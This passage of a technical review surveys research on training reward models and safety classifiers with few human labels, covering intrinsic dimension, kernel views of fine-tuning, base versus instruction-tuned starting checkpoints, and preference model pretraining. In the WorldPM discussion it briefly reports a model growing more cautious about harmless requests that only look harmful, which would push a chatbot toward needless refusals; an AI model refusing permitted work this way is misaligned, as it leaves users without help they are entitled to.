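where θ_0 is the starting checkpoint, z is a short list of d numbers, and P is a fixed random rule that spreads those numbers over all the weights. Training adjusts only z. They repeated this with different values of d and looked for the smallest that reached 90% of the score of full fine-tuning. That value is their estimate of the task's intrinsic dimension.

Training 207 numbers was enough for RoBERTa-Large on MRPC, a task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, which has about 3,700 training examples. The older BERT-Base needed 1,608. These counts include the new classification head, which Aghajanyan and colleagues trained through the same few numbers. They also retrained a smaller RoBERTa from scratch and found that the intrinsic dimension of six tasks kept falling during pretraining, although pretraining never used those tasks. Larger models also tended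 to have lower intrinsic dimensions.

They then derived a limit on the error for new examples:

test error ≤ training error + O(√(d/m))

Here m is the number of labels, and O(…) hides a constant factor. If d falls by a factor of eight, the second term stays the same with about an eighth as many labels. This is the same relationship as in the regression guide. Based on their intrinsic dimensions, BERT-Base would need almost eight times as many labels as RoBERTa-Large on MRPC for the same guarantee.

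The limit strictly applies only to models trained through the short list z, and Aghajanyan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had shown that ordinary training stays within such a small space. The 90% threshold is also lenient. If full fine-tuning reaches 85% accuracy, the target is 76.5%, and getting from there to 85% might take many more numbers. Aghajanyan and colleagues measured pretrained models, so it is an extrapolation to say that instruction tuning would lower the dimension of a new judgement as more pretraining did.

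### When full fine-tuning is almost a linear problem

Another explanation for learning from few labels is that a well-prepared model hardly has to change. For small changes to the weights, the output of any network f on an input x is approximately

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ_0) + g(x)·(θ − θ_0)

where g(x) is the gradient, a list of how strongly each weight affects the output for x. If the gradients also stay nearly constant during training, they act as fixed features, and fine-tuning all the weights becomes a linear problem. For a reward model, the change in the gap between two scores is (g(good) − g(bad))·(θ − θ_0). Training is then logistic regression on a difference again, with gradients in place of internal vectors and the model's original score gap as a starting point.

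The dot product g(x)·g(x′), called the kernel, determines how much a training step on example x′ changes the output for example x. If responses that are bad for the same reason have similar gradients, training on a label for one also corrects the scores of the others.

*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) proved that fine-tuning behaves this way in very wide networks when a prompt turns the task into one that the pretrained model can already do. The initial errors are then small, so the weights barely need to change. Fine-tuning with a new random head can't meet this condition, because the first outputs are wrong however good the rest of the model is.

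Malladi and colleagues tested the theory on RoBERTa-base with 14 tasks and 16 or 64 examples per class. For each task, they compared normal fine-tuning with a linear method that used only the model's kernel from before fine-tuning. With a prompt, the kernel method came close to fine-tuning on 12 tasks, and on eight of these, fine-tuning stayed close to linear. On film reviews, with 32 labels in total, the kernel method scored 88.3% and fine-tuning 89.0%. Without a prompt, the kernel method trailed fine-tuning by up to 16 points on tasks where it trailed by only 3 points with a prompt. A random starting head can't explain the larger gap, because they had trained the new head first with the other weights frozen.

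The wording of the prompt mattered as well. The prompt for classifying questions by type put the answer word and a colon in front of the question, which barely indicates the task. With 16 examples per class, the kernel method scored 56.0% on this task, compared with 80.3% for fine-tuning. The entailment results fit the theory less well. The pretrained model did much better than chance on two entailment tasks that the kernel method couldn't solve, and close to chance on two that the kernel method could solve.

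Instruction tuning should make more prompts suitable, because it trains the model to follow written definitions and answer with specified words. Malladi and colleagues didn't test this, and their experiments used one small fill-in-the-blank model. Researchers have since applied kernel analysis to larger models, including Llama 3 8B in *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026).

### What the explanations predict

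If instruction tuning reduces the number of relevant directions, its benefit should shrink as the number of labels grows. In the worked example, the difference in excess error between 50 and five directions is 45σ²/n, which is 0.45σ² with 100 labels, 0.045σ² with 1,000 and 0.0045σ² with 10,000. With frozen features, 50 directions still require ten times as many labels as five to reach the same excess error. If training also changes the features, a large set of labels improves the base model's vectors, so this ratio should fall too. An accuracy gain that persists as labels increase would instead suggest that the base model's vectors omit information, which no linear head can recover.

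If better internal features cause the gain from instruction tuning, it should also persist when the reward model or classifier uses a new, randomly initialized head. If the gain came only from the model's existing mapping to answer words, a new head would remove it. The gain may still be smaller with a random head because, in the kernel view, such a head violates the condition that keeps fine-tuning close to linear. Experiments like those by Ahrabian and colleagues can test this by training reward models with new heads from both base and instruction-tuned checkpoints.

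Frozen features allow an even cleaner test, because training can't repair a poor starting point. Kirin's regression picked the preferred reply 55.5% of the time on the base version of Ouro, 56.5% on the Thinking version and 57.0% on a version tuned with reinforcement learning. Only the 1.5-point gap between the base and reinforcement-learning versions was clearly more than chance. But we can learn little about small datasets from this comparison, since every regression had 32,000 training pairs. The comparison also used an earlier set-up that cut off the final replies of some long conversations, which lowered the scores.

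The gain from instruction tuning should be largest where the tuning data resembles the judgement. This follows from the conditions in the proof by Du and colleagues, but the answer-word explanation predicts it too, because a model already trained on similar verdicts will give better first answers. An experiment that varies this resemblance can therefore separate the two explanations only if it also uses a random head. The gain may be smaller in safety work, because most instruction examples show only a desired output and give the model little training in recognising what makes a response harmful.

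## Starting a reward model from a base or an instruction-tuned checkpoint

At least three groups have trained reward models from both base and instruction-tuned checkpoints. OpenAI saw little difference in 2022. Two studies from 2025 compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with a supervised fine-tuned version. The reward model trained from the fine-tuned version scored 11 points higher in one study and 3 points higher in the other. The study with the larger gap used far fewer labels.

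### OpenAI's comparison with GPT-3

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Its reward model had 6 billion weights and started from a GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on nine public language datasets, including BoolQ and MultiNLI. The researchers write in an appendix that this choice was mostly historical and that they got similar results when they started from plain GPT-3 or from their supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model, but they give no figures. In the main text, they name the SFT model as the starting point, so it isn't entirely clear which checkpoint they used.

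OpenAI's training set covered 33,207 prompts, and an annotator ranked four to nine responses to each. Four responses form 6 pairs and nine form 36, so the set had between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs before OpenAI dropped the ties. Some pairs are redundant (if A beats B and B beats C, comparing A with C adds nothing), but the set is still large enough that any advantage from the starting checkpoint could have disappeared during training.

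Label noise may also have hidden a difference. OpenAI's annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and in a separate experiment its reward models predicted their choices with 72.4% accuracy. A better starting checkpoint probably could not have raised measured accuracy by much.

### Ratings for 10,000 prompts

Ahrabian and colleagues used a much smaller dataset to compare the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with several post-trained versions, including Tulu 3 from the Allen Institute for AI. Tulu 3 is useful because the institute released a checkpoint from each stage of training: supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

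The labels came from a dataset that Wang, Dong and colleagues collected at Nvidia and described in *HelpSteer2* (2024). It has 21,362 responses to 10,681 prompts, and 95% of the data is for training. Annotators rated each response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The reward model therefore had a new linear layer with five outputs, and training minimised the squared difference between these outputs and the ratings. Ahrabian and colleagues combined the five outputs into a single score with a weighted sum, choosing the weights that ordered the most validation pairs correctly. They tried ten learning rates for each checkpoint and went through the data twice.

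The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs in four categories.

| Starting checkpoint | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 93.9 | 53.7 | 64.7 | 79.1 | 72.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after SFT | 95.3 | 70.8 | 84.9 | 85.8 | 84.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after DPO | 94.7 | 69.1 | 82.3 | 80.1 | 81.6 |
| Tulu 3 8B, final | 93.3 | 65.6 | 83.5 | 78.5 | 80.2 |
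| Llama 3.1 Instruct, 8B | 95.3 | 68.2 | 84.6 | 84.7 | 83.2 |

Supervised fine-tuning added 20 points on safety and 17 on hard chat, where the base checkpoint had scored barely above chance. It added almost nothing on ordinary chat, where every checkpoint scored well.

None of the five ratings measures safety, so much of the tuned checkpoint's safety judgement probably came from its earlier training. Ahrabian and colleagues likewise attribute the gains on safety and hard chat to related examples in the post-training data. But a large enough base model can also do well on safety with these ratings. Wang, Dong and colleagues trained the base version of Llama 3 70B on the same dataset, and it scored 92.8 on safety and 88.8 overall.

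In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3.1 70B Instruct on the five ratings and reached 92.4 overall, 3.6 points more than the 70B base model. Part of the difference may come from the newer version of Llama. They also report that the Instruct checkpoint did better than the Llama 3.1 70B base checkpoint in early tests, but they don't give scores.

Ten thousand prompts is small for a preference dataset, but building this one took a lot of work. At least three people rated every response on all five qualities, so the final set has about 320,000 ratings. Nvidia and its contractor threw out roughly half of what they collected.

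The 11-point gain also applies only to training on ratings. Ahrabian and colleagues also trained Tulu 3 with the Bradley–Terry loss, using the 6,766 training pairs that Wang, Bukharin and colleagues collected for the same responses. With this loss, the SFT checkpoint scored 62.1, the DPO checkpoint 58.6 and the final one 58.8. They give no score for the base checkpoint. These runs made a single pass through the pairs in batches of 64, or about 106 updates, and they describe this kind of training as less stable. With this little data, choosing ratings over pairs made a difference of 22 points for the SFT checkpoint, which is more than the difference between a base and a tuned start.

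### Training on 350,000 pairs

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues trained 120 reward models for *RewardBench 2*, this time with the Bradley–Terry loss. Their full training set combined 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o, which the Allen Institute assembled for Tulu 3, with 80,000 pairs that the company Skywork selected from existing datasets. The benchmark is harder than the original RewardBench. For most of its 1,865 prompts, a reward model must score the one correct response above three wrong ones, so guessing yields 25%.

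| Starting checkpoint | Factuality | Precise instructions | Maths | Safety | Focus | Ties | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 72.0 | 36.2 | 61.2 | 82.7 | 83.2 | 54.1 | 64.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after SFT | 73.3 | 38.8 | 57.9 | 89.8 | 88.9 | 60.6 | 68.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after DPO | 75.2 | 38.8 | 62.8 | 86.0 | 85.5 | 64.0 | 68.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B, final | 76.4 | 40.0 | 61.7 | 86.4 | 84.8 | 62.8 | 68.7 |
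| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 74.3 | 44.4 | 61.7 | 89.6 | 90.7 | 76.4 | 72.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, base | 69.9 | 36.2 | 68.3 | 83.1 | 80.8 | 71.1 | 68.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 74.7 | 44.4 | 71.6 | 79.8 | 81.4 | 87.6 | 73.3 |

Every post-trained checkpoint had a higher average score than its base version, but a large share of the lead came from the ties category, which counts for only a sixth of the average. This category contains 102 handwritten questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it scores all the right answers above all the wrong ones without strongly preferring one right answer to another. Ties accounts for nearly half of the 7.9 points that Llama Instruct gained over its base version, and more than half of the 5.1 points that Qwen Instruct gained.

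Qwen Instruct scored 3.3 points lower on safety than its base version. This could be due to chance, because the category has 450 prompts and each score has a standard error of nearly two points. Tulu SFT and Llama Instruct both gained about seven points on safety.

For each checkpoint, Malik and colleagues trained models with different settings and random seeds, then reported the one that scored highest on the benchmark itself. They also did most of their early search for settings with Tulu SFT. This may have favoured it over the base checkpoint, because more attempts tend to produce a higher best score. The three-point lead is small enough for this to matter.

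### Whether later stages of post-training hurt

In the experiment with ratings, Tulu 3's average fell by 2.6 points after DPO and by another 1.4 after reinforcement learning. Ahrabian and colleagues suggest that these stages focus on matching human preferences and slightly degrade other abilities. This agrees with Sinha and colleagues' finding that DPO can make preferences harder to read from a model's internal vectors. A model trained to produce good answers may also lose some of the features that distinguish one kind of bad answer from another, but nobody has tested this.

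The drop in reasoning is harder to explain, because the final stage includes training on mathematics. The mix of questions in RewardBench probably explains little of it. Ahrabian and colleagues point out that 69% of the benchmark's reasoning pairs are about code, but its usual scoring gives mathematics and code equal weight, as Wang, Bukharin and colleagues describe.

With 350,000 pairs, the average rose from 68.2 to 68.7. Scores fell on safety and rose on factuality and maths. Perhaps training on a large set of labels repairs whatever the later stages damage. However, the DPO checkpoint had already been trained on the 270,000 Tulu pairs that made up most of the reward model's training set, and this repeated training could have hidden some damage.

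*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that, with the Bradley–Terry loss, Qwen3 reasoning models consistently made worse reward models than Qwen2.5 Instruct models of the same size. This is another reason not to assume that the most heavily trained checkpoint is the best starting point. However, the two families also differ in pretraining, so the reasoning training may not be the cause.

### The share of errors that tuning removed

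Points on two different benchmarks aren't comparable, but the share of errors removed gives a rough common scale:

share removed = (tuned score − base score) / (100 − base score)

For the SFT checkpoint trained on ratings, that is (84.2 − 72.9) / (100 − 72.9), or 42%.

| Tuned checkpoint | Labels | Base score | Tuned score | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu SFT | Ratings for 10,000 prompts | 72.9 | 84.2 | 42% |
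| Tulu SFT | 350,000 pairs | 64.9 | 68.2 | 9% |
| Llama Instruct | Ratings for 10,000 prompts | 72.9 | 83.2 | 38% |
| Llama Instruct | 350,000 pairs | 64.9 | 72.8 | 23% |
| Qwen Instruct | 350,000 pairs | 68.2 | 73.3 | 16% |
| Tulu SFT, safety only | Ratings for 10,000 prompts | 64.7 | 84.9 | 57% |
| Tulu SFT, safety only | 350,000 pairs | 82.7 | 89.8 | 41% |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) removed 42% of errors at the smaller data size, but only 9% with about 35 times as many prompts or pairs. This result and OpenAI's are consistent with instruction tuning mainly reducing the number of labels needed. But the decline is much smaller for Llama Instruct, and on safety the SFT checkpoint still removed 41% of errors after training on 350,000 pairs. If the safety benefit really persists with that much data, the tuned checkpoint may contain something that training on these labels doesn't provide.

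The comparison doesn't prove that the number of labels caused the decline. One study used human ratings and the other mostly GPT-4o's preferences, and their benchmarks, loss functions and training settings also differed. The choice of data can matter more than its size. When Wang, Dong and colleagues trained the same 70B base model on four datasets, its RewardBench score ranged from 66.1 to 88.8. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that training on a pool of almost all the popular public preference datasets gave worse results than training on a curated mixture.

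The four-way format of *RewardBench 2* probably isn't the main cause of the gap. Suppose each of the three wrong responses has the same independent chance of outscoring the right one. A score of 64.9% then corresponds to an accuracy of 86.6% on single pairs (the cube root of 0.649), and 68.2% to 88.0%. On that scale, tuning removed 11% of errors, still far below 42%. The independence assumption is crude and doesn't suit the ties category, but it would have to be badly wrong for the format to explain the gap.

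### What the new heads reveal about the features

All these reward models replace the checkpoint's output layer with a new linear layer, so the gain from starting with a tuned checkpoint must come from the rest of the network. This fits the idea that instruction tuning gives a model better internal features.

"Better features" could simply reflect familiarity with the chat format, though. In the HelpSteer2 models, the new layer reads the internal vector at the token that marks the end of a response. A chat-tuned model's training included thousands of complete answers followed by that token, but a base model's may have included few or none, so its vector there may summarise the response poorly. If this accounts for much of the gain, a few hundred ordinary conversations might teach the base model the format, and the remaining instruction examples would add little, but neither study tested this.

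Full fine-tuning also blurs the picture, because a tuned checkpoint might start with better vectors, or its vectors might improve faster during training.

### Overlap between tuning data and benchmarks

A tuned checkpoint may do well because its tuning data resembles the test. In RewardBench's safety category, the model chooses between refusing and complying with unsafe requests, and a chatbot tuned on examples of refusals has been trained on almost the same task. The safety prompts in *RewardBench 2* come from CoCoNot, an existing dataset about when a model should decline. With this overlap, developers who want a reward model to recognise ordinary refusals need fewer labels, but those writing an unusual policy can't count on the same benefit.

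The Instruct results are hard to interpret because Meta disclosed little about the training data. Wang, Dong and colleagues note that Meta reported using 10 million samples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference modelling in Llama 3, without further details. A reward model built on Llama Instruct may therefore need fewer new labels partly because Meta had already trained the checkpoint on many others. Tulu 3's SFT checkpoint gives a cleaner estimate of what instruction tuning contributes, because it precedes the preference training. Interpretation is also harder because *RewardBench 2* contains responses written by Tulu, Llama and Qwen models, and reward models slightly favour text from their own model family.

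### One pass through the labels or several

Researchers disagree about how many passes a reward model should make through its labels, and the answer affects any comparison of checkpoints. OpenAI found that several passes quickly led to overfitting. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) also recommends a single pass, because preference datasets are small compared with what a model can memorise. Malik and colleagues tested one, two and three passes, and the table shows the average scores on *RewardBench 2*.

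| Starting checkpoint | Training pairs | Learning rate | One pass | Two passes | Three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu SFT | Tulu | 0.000001 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| Tulu SFT | Tulu | 0.000003 | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| Tulu SFT | Tulu | 0.00002 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |
| Tulu SFT | Skywork | 0.000003 | 65.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen Instruct | Tulu | 0.000003 | 63.4 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

In four of the five set-ups, two passes worked better than one, and a third pass never improved on the second. At the highest learning rate, every extra pass hurt. The results may therefore disagree less than they seem to, since a second pass could help when the first has changed the weights too little and hurt when it has changed them a lot.

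The number of times a model sees each response in one pass can also vary. When OpenAI shuffled all its pairs together, each response appeared in three to eight comparisons, and the model overfitted within a single pass. OpenAI solved this by putting all the pairs from each prompt in the same batch.

With few labels, training for only one pass over the data could exaggerate the benefit of instruction tuning. A base checkpoint probably needs more training than an instruction-tuned one, and a hundred or so updates may not be enough. A fair comparison would use validation data to choose the number of passes and the learning rate separately for each checkpoint. Ahrabian and colleagues chose the learning rate this way and kept the best model saved during training, but they fixed the number of passes.

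A second pass left Qwen Instruct's average score almost unchanged but lowered its safety score from 88.0 to 78.4. This 9.6-point drop is about three times the safety gap between Qwen's base and Instruct checkpoints, so that gap may reflect the choice of training settings more than instruction tuning. For a safety reward model, the safety score is therefore a better basis than the average for choosing settings.

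### The missing learning curve

No published study appears to have trained reward models from both a base and an instruction-tuned checkpoint on increasing amounts of the same preference data, such as 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 pairs. Without that comparison, nobody can convert the gains above into a number of labels saved. An 11-point lead with 10,000 prompts could mean that the base checkpoint would need twice as many labels to catch up, or that it would never catch up.

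Researchers have drawn such curves to compare things other than starting checkpoints. *ResponseRank* (2025) varied the number of training pairs to test a method that uses agreement between annotators to estimate how much better the preferred response is. On *RewardBench 2*, the method matched the final score of ordinary Bradley–Terry training with about 30% fewer pairs. The same design would work for checkpoints. The closest existing measurements are by Askell and colleagues, who looked at how many fewer labels a model needs if it first trains on inexpensive public comparisons.

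## Pretraining on cheap preference data before the scarce labels

Instruction tuning mostly trains a model to write answers, but a reward model has to judge them, so Askell and colleagues added a stage of practice in judging called preference model pretraining (PMP). In PMP, a language model trains on millions of cheap public comparisons before it trains on the small set of human comparisons that the developer cares about. They consider PMP closely related to the tuning used for FLAN and T0, which covers a large variety of simple tasks. FLAMe combines the two ideas by training on human judgements written as instructions.

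### Comparisons from votes and reverted edits

Askell and colleagues took the cheap comparisons from three websites where people had already judged each other's writing.

| Source | Training pairs | The better text in each pair |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 5.8 million | The answer with the higher vote score |
| Reddit | 1.1 million | The comment with more upvotes |
| Wikipedia | 1.4 million | The page section after an editor had undone suspected vandalism |

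The StackExchange score is log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the person who asked the question accepted the answer. Two answers can form a pair only if their scores differ, which excludes some pairs where the difference in votes means little. For example, an accepted answer with 15 upvotes scores 5 and can be paired with an unaccepted one with 3 upvotes, which scores 2. Unaccepted answers with 6 and 7 upvotes both score 3, so they can't be paired.

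Askell and colleagues trained models with 13 million to 52 billion weights for one pass through the mixture, then fine-tuned them separately on seven datasets: pairs of summaries ranked by people, HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible continuation of a described event), and five sets of moral judgements, covering commonsense morality, duties, justice, virtue and utilitarianism. The public comparisons have little in common with most of these tasks, and the researchers left out a Reddit forum where users judge each other's behaviour because it overlapped with the commonsense morality test.

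### Results with 500 and 5,000 pairs

With 500 fine-tuning pairs, PMP significantly improved average accuracy in models with more than about 1 billion weights, but smaller models did not appear to benefit. The large models gained less with 5,000 pairs. The paper plots these gains without giving their numerical values. For the 52-billion-weight model, PMP helped most with fewer than about 10,000 pairs, although it often raised the final accuracy too.

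The size threshold matters for safety classifiers, which often have to be small and cheap to run. But the models tested date from 2021 and were trained on 400 billion tokens, far fewer than small models get now. A current model with 500 million weights might well benefit from pretraining on preference data.

### Binarisation

PMP worked better when Askell and colleagues changed the format of the public comparisons. They call this binarisation:

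1. Take a pair in which text A beat text B.
2. Write A twice, once with the label "GOOD" in front and once with "BAD". Train the model to score the "GOOD" version higher.
3. Write B twice in the same way, and train the model to score the "BAD" version higher.

Each original pair becomes two, with the combined loss

L = −log σ(r(GOOD:A) − r(BAD:A)) − log σ(r(BAD:B) − r(GOOD:B))

The loss never compares A with B directly, so it would stay the same if both versions of A scored five points higher. The model therefore learns which label suits a text, but not how the text should rank against others.

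Models pretrained on binarised data were more accurate after fine-tuning than models pretrained on the original rankings, by an average of 5 points with 500 fine-tuning pairs and 2 points with 5,000. The advantage varied a lot between datasets. Both groups of models had PMP, so these figures don't measure the gain over having no PMP.

The result surprised some of the researchers. They suggest that a model trained on rankings learns a fixed order, which fine-tuning may then have to rearrange. For example, StackExchange voters may prefer long, thorough answers, while a good summary is short. Fine-tuning then uses some of the scarce labels to undo the earlier preference.

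They tested this explanation by training models to learn a random order of 676 made-up symbols from pairs. They first pretrained the models on versions of that order with 10, 40, 160 or 640 random swaps. The more swaps there were, the more labels the models needed afterwards, and with enough swaps the pretraining was worse than no pretraining. Pretraining that only sorted the symbols into a good half and a bad half worked about as well as pretraining on a moderately scrambled order. Binarisation therefore gives up some benefit when the public ranking suits the new task, but limits the damage when it doesn't.

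The symbols are simpler than real text because each symbol always belongs to the same half, while a decent forum answer gets the label "GOOD" when paired with a poor answer and "BAD" when paired with an excellent one.

A preference model that has learned to rank answers by helpfulness can rank them wrongly for safety. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) kept preference model pretraining (PMP) as a stage before training on conversations with crowdworkers. They found that preference models trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. Forum votes mostly reward helpful answers, so pretraining on them could prepare a safety reward model poorly. In their experiments, training on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons solved the problem,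 and larger models were less sensitive to the proportions.

### Learning to write the better text as well

Comparisons alone made poor pretraining. Askell and colleagues added the ordinary next-token loss on the better text of each pair:

L_total = L_comparison + L_next-token(better text)

They then tested each loss separately. With the next-token loss alone, the model did about as well as one without PMP. With the comparison loss alone, it learned faster from very few labels but eventually fell behind the model without PMP. Only the two losses together consistently reduced the number of labels needed. They suspect that training on comparisons alone lets the model rely on trivial features such as length, and that also training it to predict the text makes it keep more useful ones.

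In another experiment, they replaced the worse text in each Reddit pair with one written by a language model, so the replacement needed no votes. This version of PMP transferred much better to HellaSwag and somewhat better to summaries, with mixed results on ethics. HellaSwag's wrong answers all come from language models, as do many of the summaries, so the model may just have learned to recognise machine-written text. That would help much less with a safety policy that requires comparing machine-written responses with each other.

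### WorldPM and the size of the preference set

*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) scaled up the idea with 15 million StackExchange pairs and Qwen2.5 models of up to 72 billion weights. The team chose StackExchange after training on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. Training on StackExchange gave 84.4% on RewardBench, against 77.0% for Reddit and 69.0% for Quora. The mathematics section alone gave 83.3%, although RewardBench covers much more than mathematics. The team compared the two answers in each pair directly, without adding "GOOD" and "BAD" labels, so it isn't known whether binarisation would still help at this scale.

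They then fine-tuned models with and without this pretraining on three preference datasets, making at least two passes over the data and keeping the version with the lowest validation loss. The table shows how many points of accuracy the pretraining added, averaged over the paper's 18 reward-model tests and over the four that concern safety.

| Fine-tuning data | 7B, all tests | 7B, safety | 72B, all tests | 72B, safety |
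|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, 7,000 pairs | +2.6 | +2.1 | +3.3 | +0.9 |
| UltraFeedback, 100,000 pairs | +1.2 | −0.2 | +1.4 | −0.4 |
| RLHFlow, 800,000 pairs | +1.3 | +1.5 | +0.3 | −0.4 |

The paper reports its gains as percentages of the original score, which makes them look larger. For example, it lists a rise from 60.75 to 69.30 on a coding test as 14.08%.

For the 72-billion-weight model, the average gain shrinks steadily as the preference set grows, as one would expect if pretraining mainly reduces the number of labels needed. The comparisons of base and instruction-tuned checkpoints suggest the same. But the three datasets also differ in their prompts and in who labelled them (GPT-4 rated the UltraFeedback responses), and the smaller model gained about as much with 800,000 pairs as with 100,000. The smallest set tested has 7,000 pairs, so these results don't cover the smaller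 sizes where Askell and colleagues found the largest benefit.

Most of the 72-billion-weight model's gain came from questions with checkable answers. With HelpSteer2, scores on these rose by 5.2 points on average, compared with 0.9 on safety. Safety scores were already high on three of the four tests, which left little room for improvement. Late in pretraining, the model also became more cautious about requests that only look harmful, while its ability to recognise truly harmful content levelled off. A safety reward model with this tendency would push a chatbot towards needless refusals.

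WorldPM also lends some support to Askell and colleagues' suspicion about length. Very early in training, the model was right on 82% of pairs where people preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% of pairs where they preferred the shorter one. With more data, accuracy on the second group rose slowly and the model relied less on length. A developer who trains on only a few hundred thousand cheap pairs might therefore get a model that has mostly learned to prefer longer answers.

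### POLAR

Forum votes are cheap but limited in number. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, introduced POLAR, which makes its own comparisons without any votes. Given the start of a text, one language model writes two continuations, A₁ and A₂, and a different model writes a third, B₁. POLAR takes A₁ as a reference and learns to give A₂ a higher score than B₁:

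L = −log σ(r(prompt, A₁, A₂) − r(prompt, A₁, B₁))

POLAR learns to tell whether two texts come from the same model, but not whether either is good. The texts came from 184 models and training checkpoints, and the larger version of POLAR, with 7 billion weights, trained on 3.6 trillion tokens.

POLAR still benefits from human labels after pretraining. Annotators ranked three responses to each of about 150,000 prompts. The best response serves as the reference, and POLAR learns to score the second-best above the third. Training on these rankings raised the 1.8-billion-parameter version's average accuracy on human preferences from 66.3% to 74.0%, and its accuracy on harmlessness from 65.7% to 74.2%.

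Dou and colleagues also trained reward models on the same labels without the POLAR pretraining. These models had competitive accuracy on preference tests but were less useful for training chatbots. A chatbot that averaged 56.5 on 20 benchmarks reached 60.8 when trained with the 7-billion-parameter reward model without POLAR pretraining, and 63.2 with the POLAR version. Most of the evidence on saving labels comes from accuracy on held-out pairs, which could miss a benefit like this.

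Dou and colleagues' claim that POLAR needs far fewer labels than its rivals rests on a misleading comparison. They compare POLAR's 150,000 examples with 15 million for WorldPM, nearly all of them free forum votes, and 40 million for a Skywork model that they describe elsewhere in the paper as trained on 80,000 pairs. They also tried only one amount of labelled data, so their results can't show how many labels the pretraining saves.

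Pretraining the larger version of POLAR took 912 graphics processors for 175 hours, or about 160,000 processor-hours, compared with 8 processor-hours for fine-tuning. The reward model also needs a reference answer for every prompt when in use. Strong models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 can write these answers for chatbot training, but a safety classifier that screens new messages has no reference to compare them with.

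### Cheap comparisons in 2026

Recent work trains reward models without annotated preferences. *WildReward* (2026) uses the feedback in ordinary user-chatbot conversations, and reports that the resulting models match or beat conventional reward models. Fan and colleagues (2026), as cited in Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, treat the real continuation of a web text as the better response and continuations of other texts as the worse ones.

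Li and colleagues worked with images and captions. They changed one fact in a caption from the web and trained a linear head on a frozen model to score the original higher than the edited version. For example, the fence in "two brown horses beside a red fence" might become blue. A program made 22,000 such pairs in ten seconds. With 15,000 pairs, a frozen model gained 3 to 5 points more from these edits than from the same number of curated preference pairs. The curated pairs did much better once the whole model was trainable, gaining 11 points, so the advantage of the edits depends partly on freezing the model.

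The experiment shows how much the choice of worse text matters. When Li and colleagues used captions of other images, the head reached 99% accuracy in training but did worse on a benchmark than the untrained model, because it had learned to rely on length and style. Pairing human captions with machine-written ones also failed, scoring 36%, below chance. Askell and colleagues had good results with human and machine text on HellaSwag, where the wrong answers are machine-written. The two findings are compatible if the head learned to tell human text from machine text, which would help on HellaSwag but hurt on the benchmark Li and colleagues used.

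In another experiment, two heads trained on different halves of the edits did about equally well on the benchmark but differed by 6.4 points at judging hallucinations. Someone preparing a model for a safety policy should therefore look for cheap pairs that differ in what the policy forbids and little else. One such pair could be two nearly identical messages, only one of which gives a dangerous quantity.

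### Saving labels without changing the starting model

Developers can also get more out of each label without changing the starting model. ResponseRank, for example, needed about 30% fewer pairs. *RLTHF* (2025) has a language model label everything, then uses a reward model to find the labels that are probably wrong and sends those to people. It matched full human annotation with 6 to 7% of the human work. This saving counts only human labels, so it isn't directly comparable with PMP's, which appears far smaller. RLTHF also relies on the language model labeling most of the other pairs correctly, which it may not do for an unusual safety policy. For 100,000 pairs, 6% is still 6,000 human labels. Both methods could be combined with PMP or instruction tuning, although the savings might overlap.

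### PMP against instruction tuning

No study seems to have compared PMP with instruction tuning using the same amount of data, computing time or money. The closest is a test by Askell and colleagues, who trained a model on the same texts as full PMP but with the next-token loss alone. Learning to imitate the better texts added almost nothing unless the model also learned to compare texts. But imitating Reddit threads is a weak substitute for instruction tuning, which has clear task definitions and many short verdicts, and the researchers themselves regard their test as continued ordinary pretraining.

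It is also unclear how much PMP would add to an instruction-tuned model. Askell and colleagues started from models with only next-token pretraining. GRAM's first stage reduced the number of labels needed even with an instruct checkpoint, but it trains the model to write responses, not to compare them. The benefits of PMP and instruction tuning could add up, or both could teach mostly the same things.

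A fair test would prepare four copies of one base model, one with instruction tuning, one with PMP, one with both and one with neither, using the same amount of compute for instruction tuning as for PMP. It would then train each copy on the same sets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 labels. For many developers, the compute used in preparation hardly matters because they can download a checkpoint someone else has trained. They only need to know which checkpoint needs the fewest new labels. If the labels concern safety, the test should include harmless requests that look dangerous, because WorldPM got worse on these as its training went on.

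## Safety classifiers trained on tens to thousands of labels

For safety classifiers, we have something close to the learning curve we lack for reward models. In 2023 Meta compared a base model with a copy already trained on about 10,500 safety judgements. The copy needed about a fifth as many labels to learn a new policy.

### Llama Guard and ToxicChat

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) starts from Llama 2 7B, a base model with 7 billion weights, and turns safety classification into an instruction task. The input has four parts: the policy as a list of numbered categories, an instruction to judge either the user or the chatbot, the conversation, and the required answer format. The model answers "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, lists the violated categories. The score is the probability of the first word.

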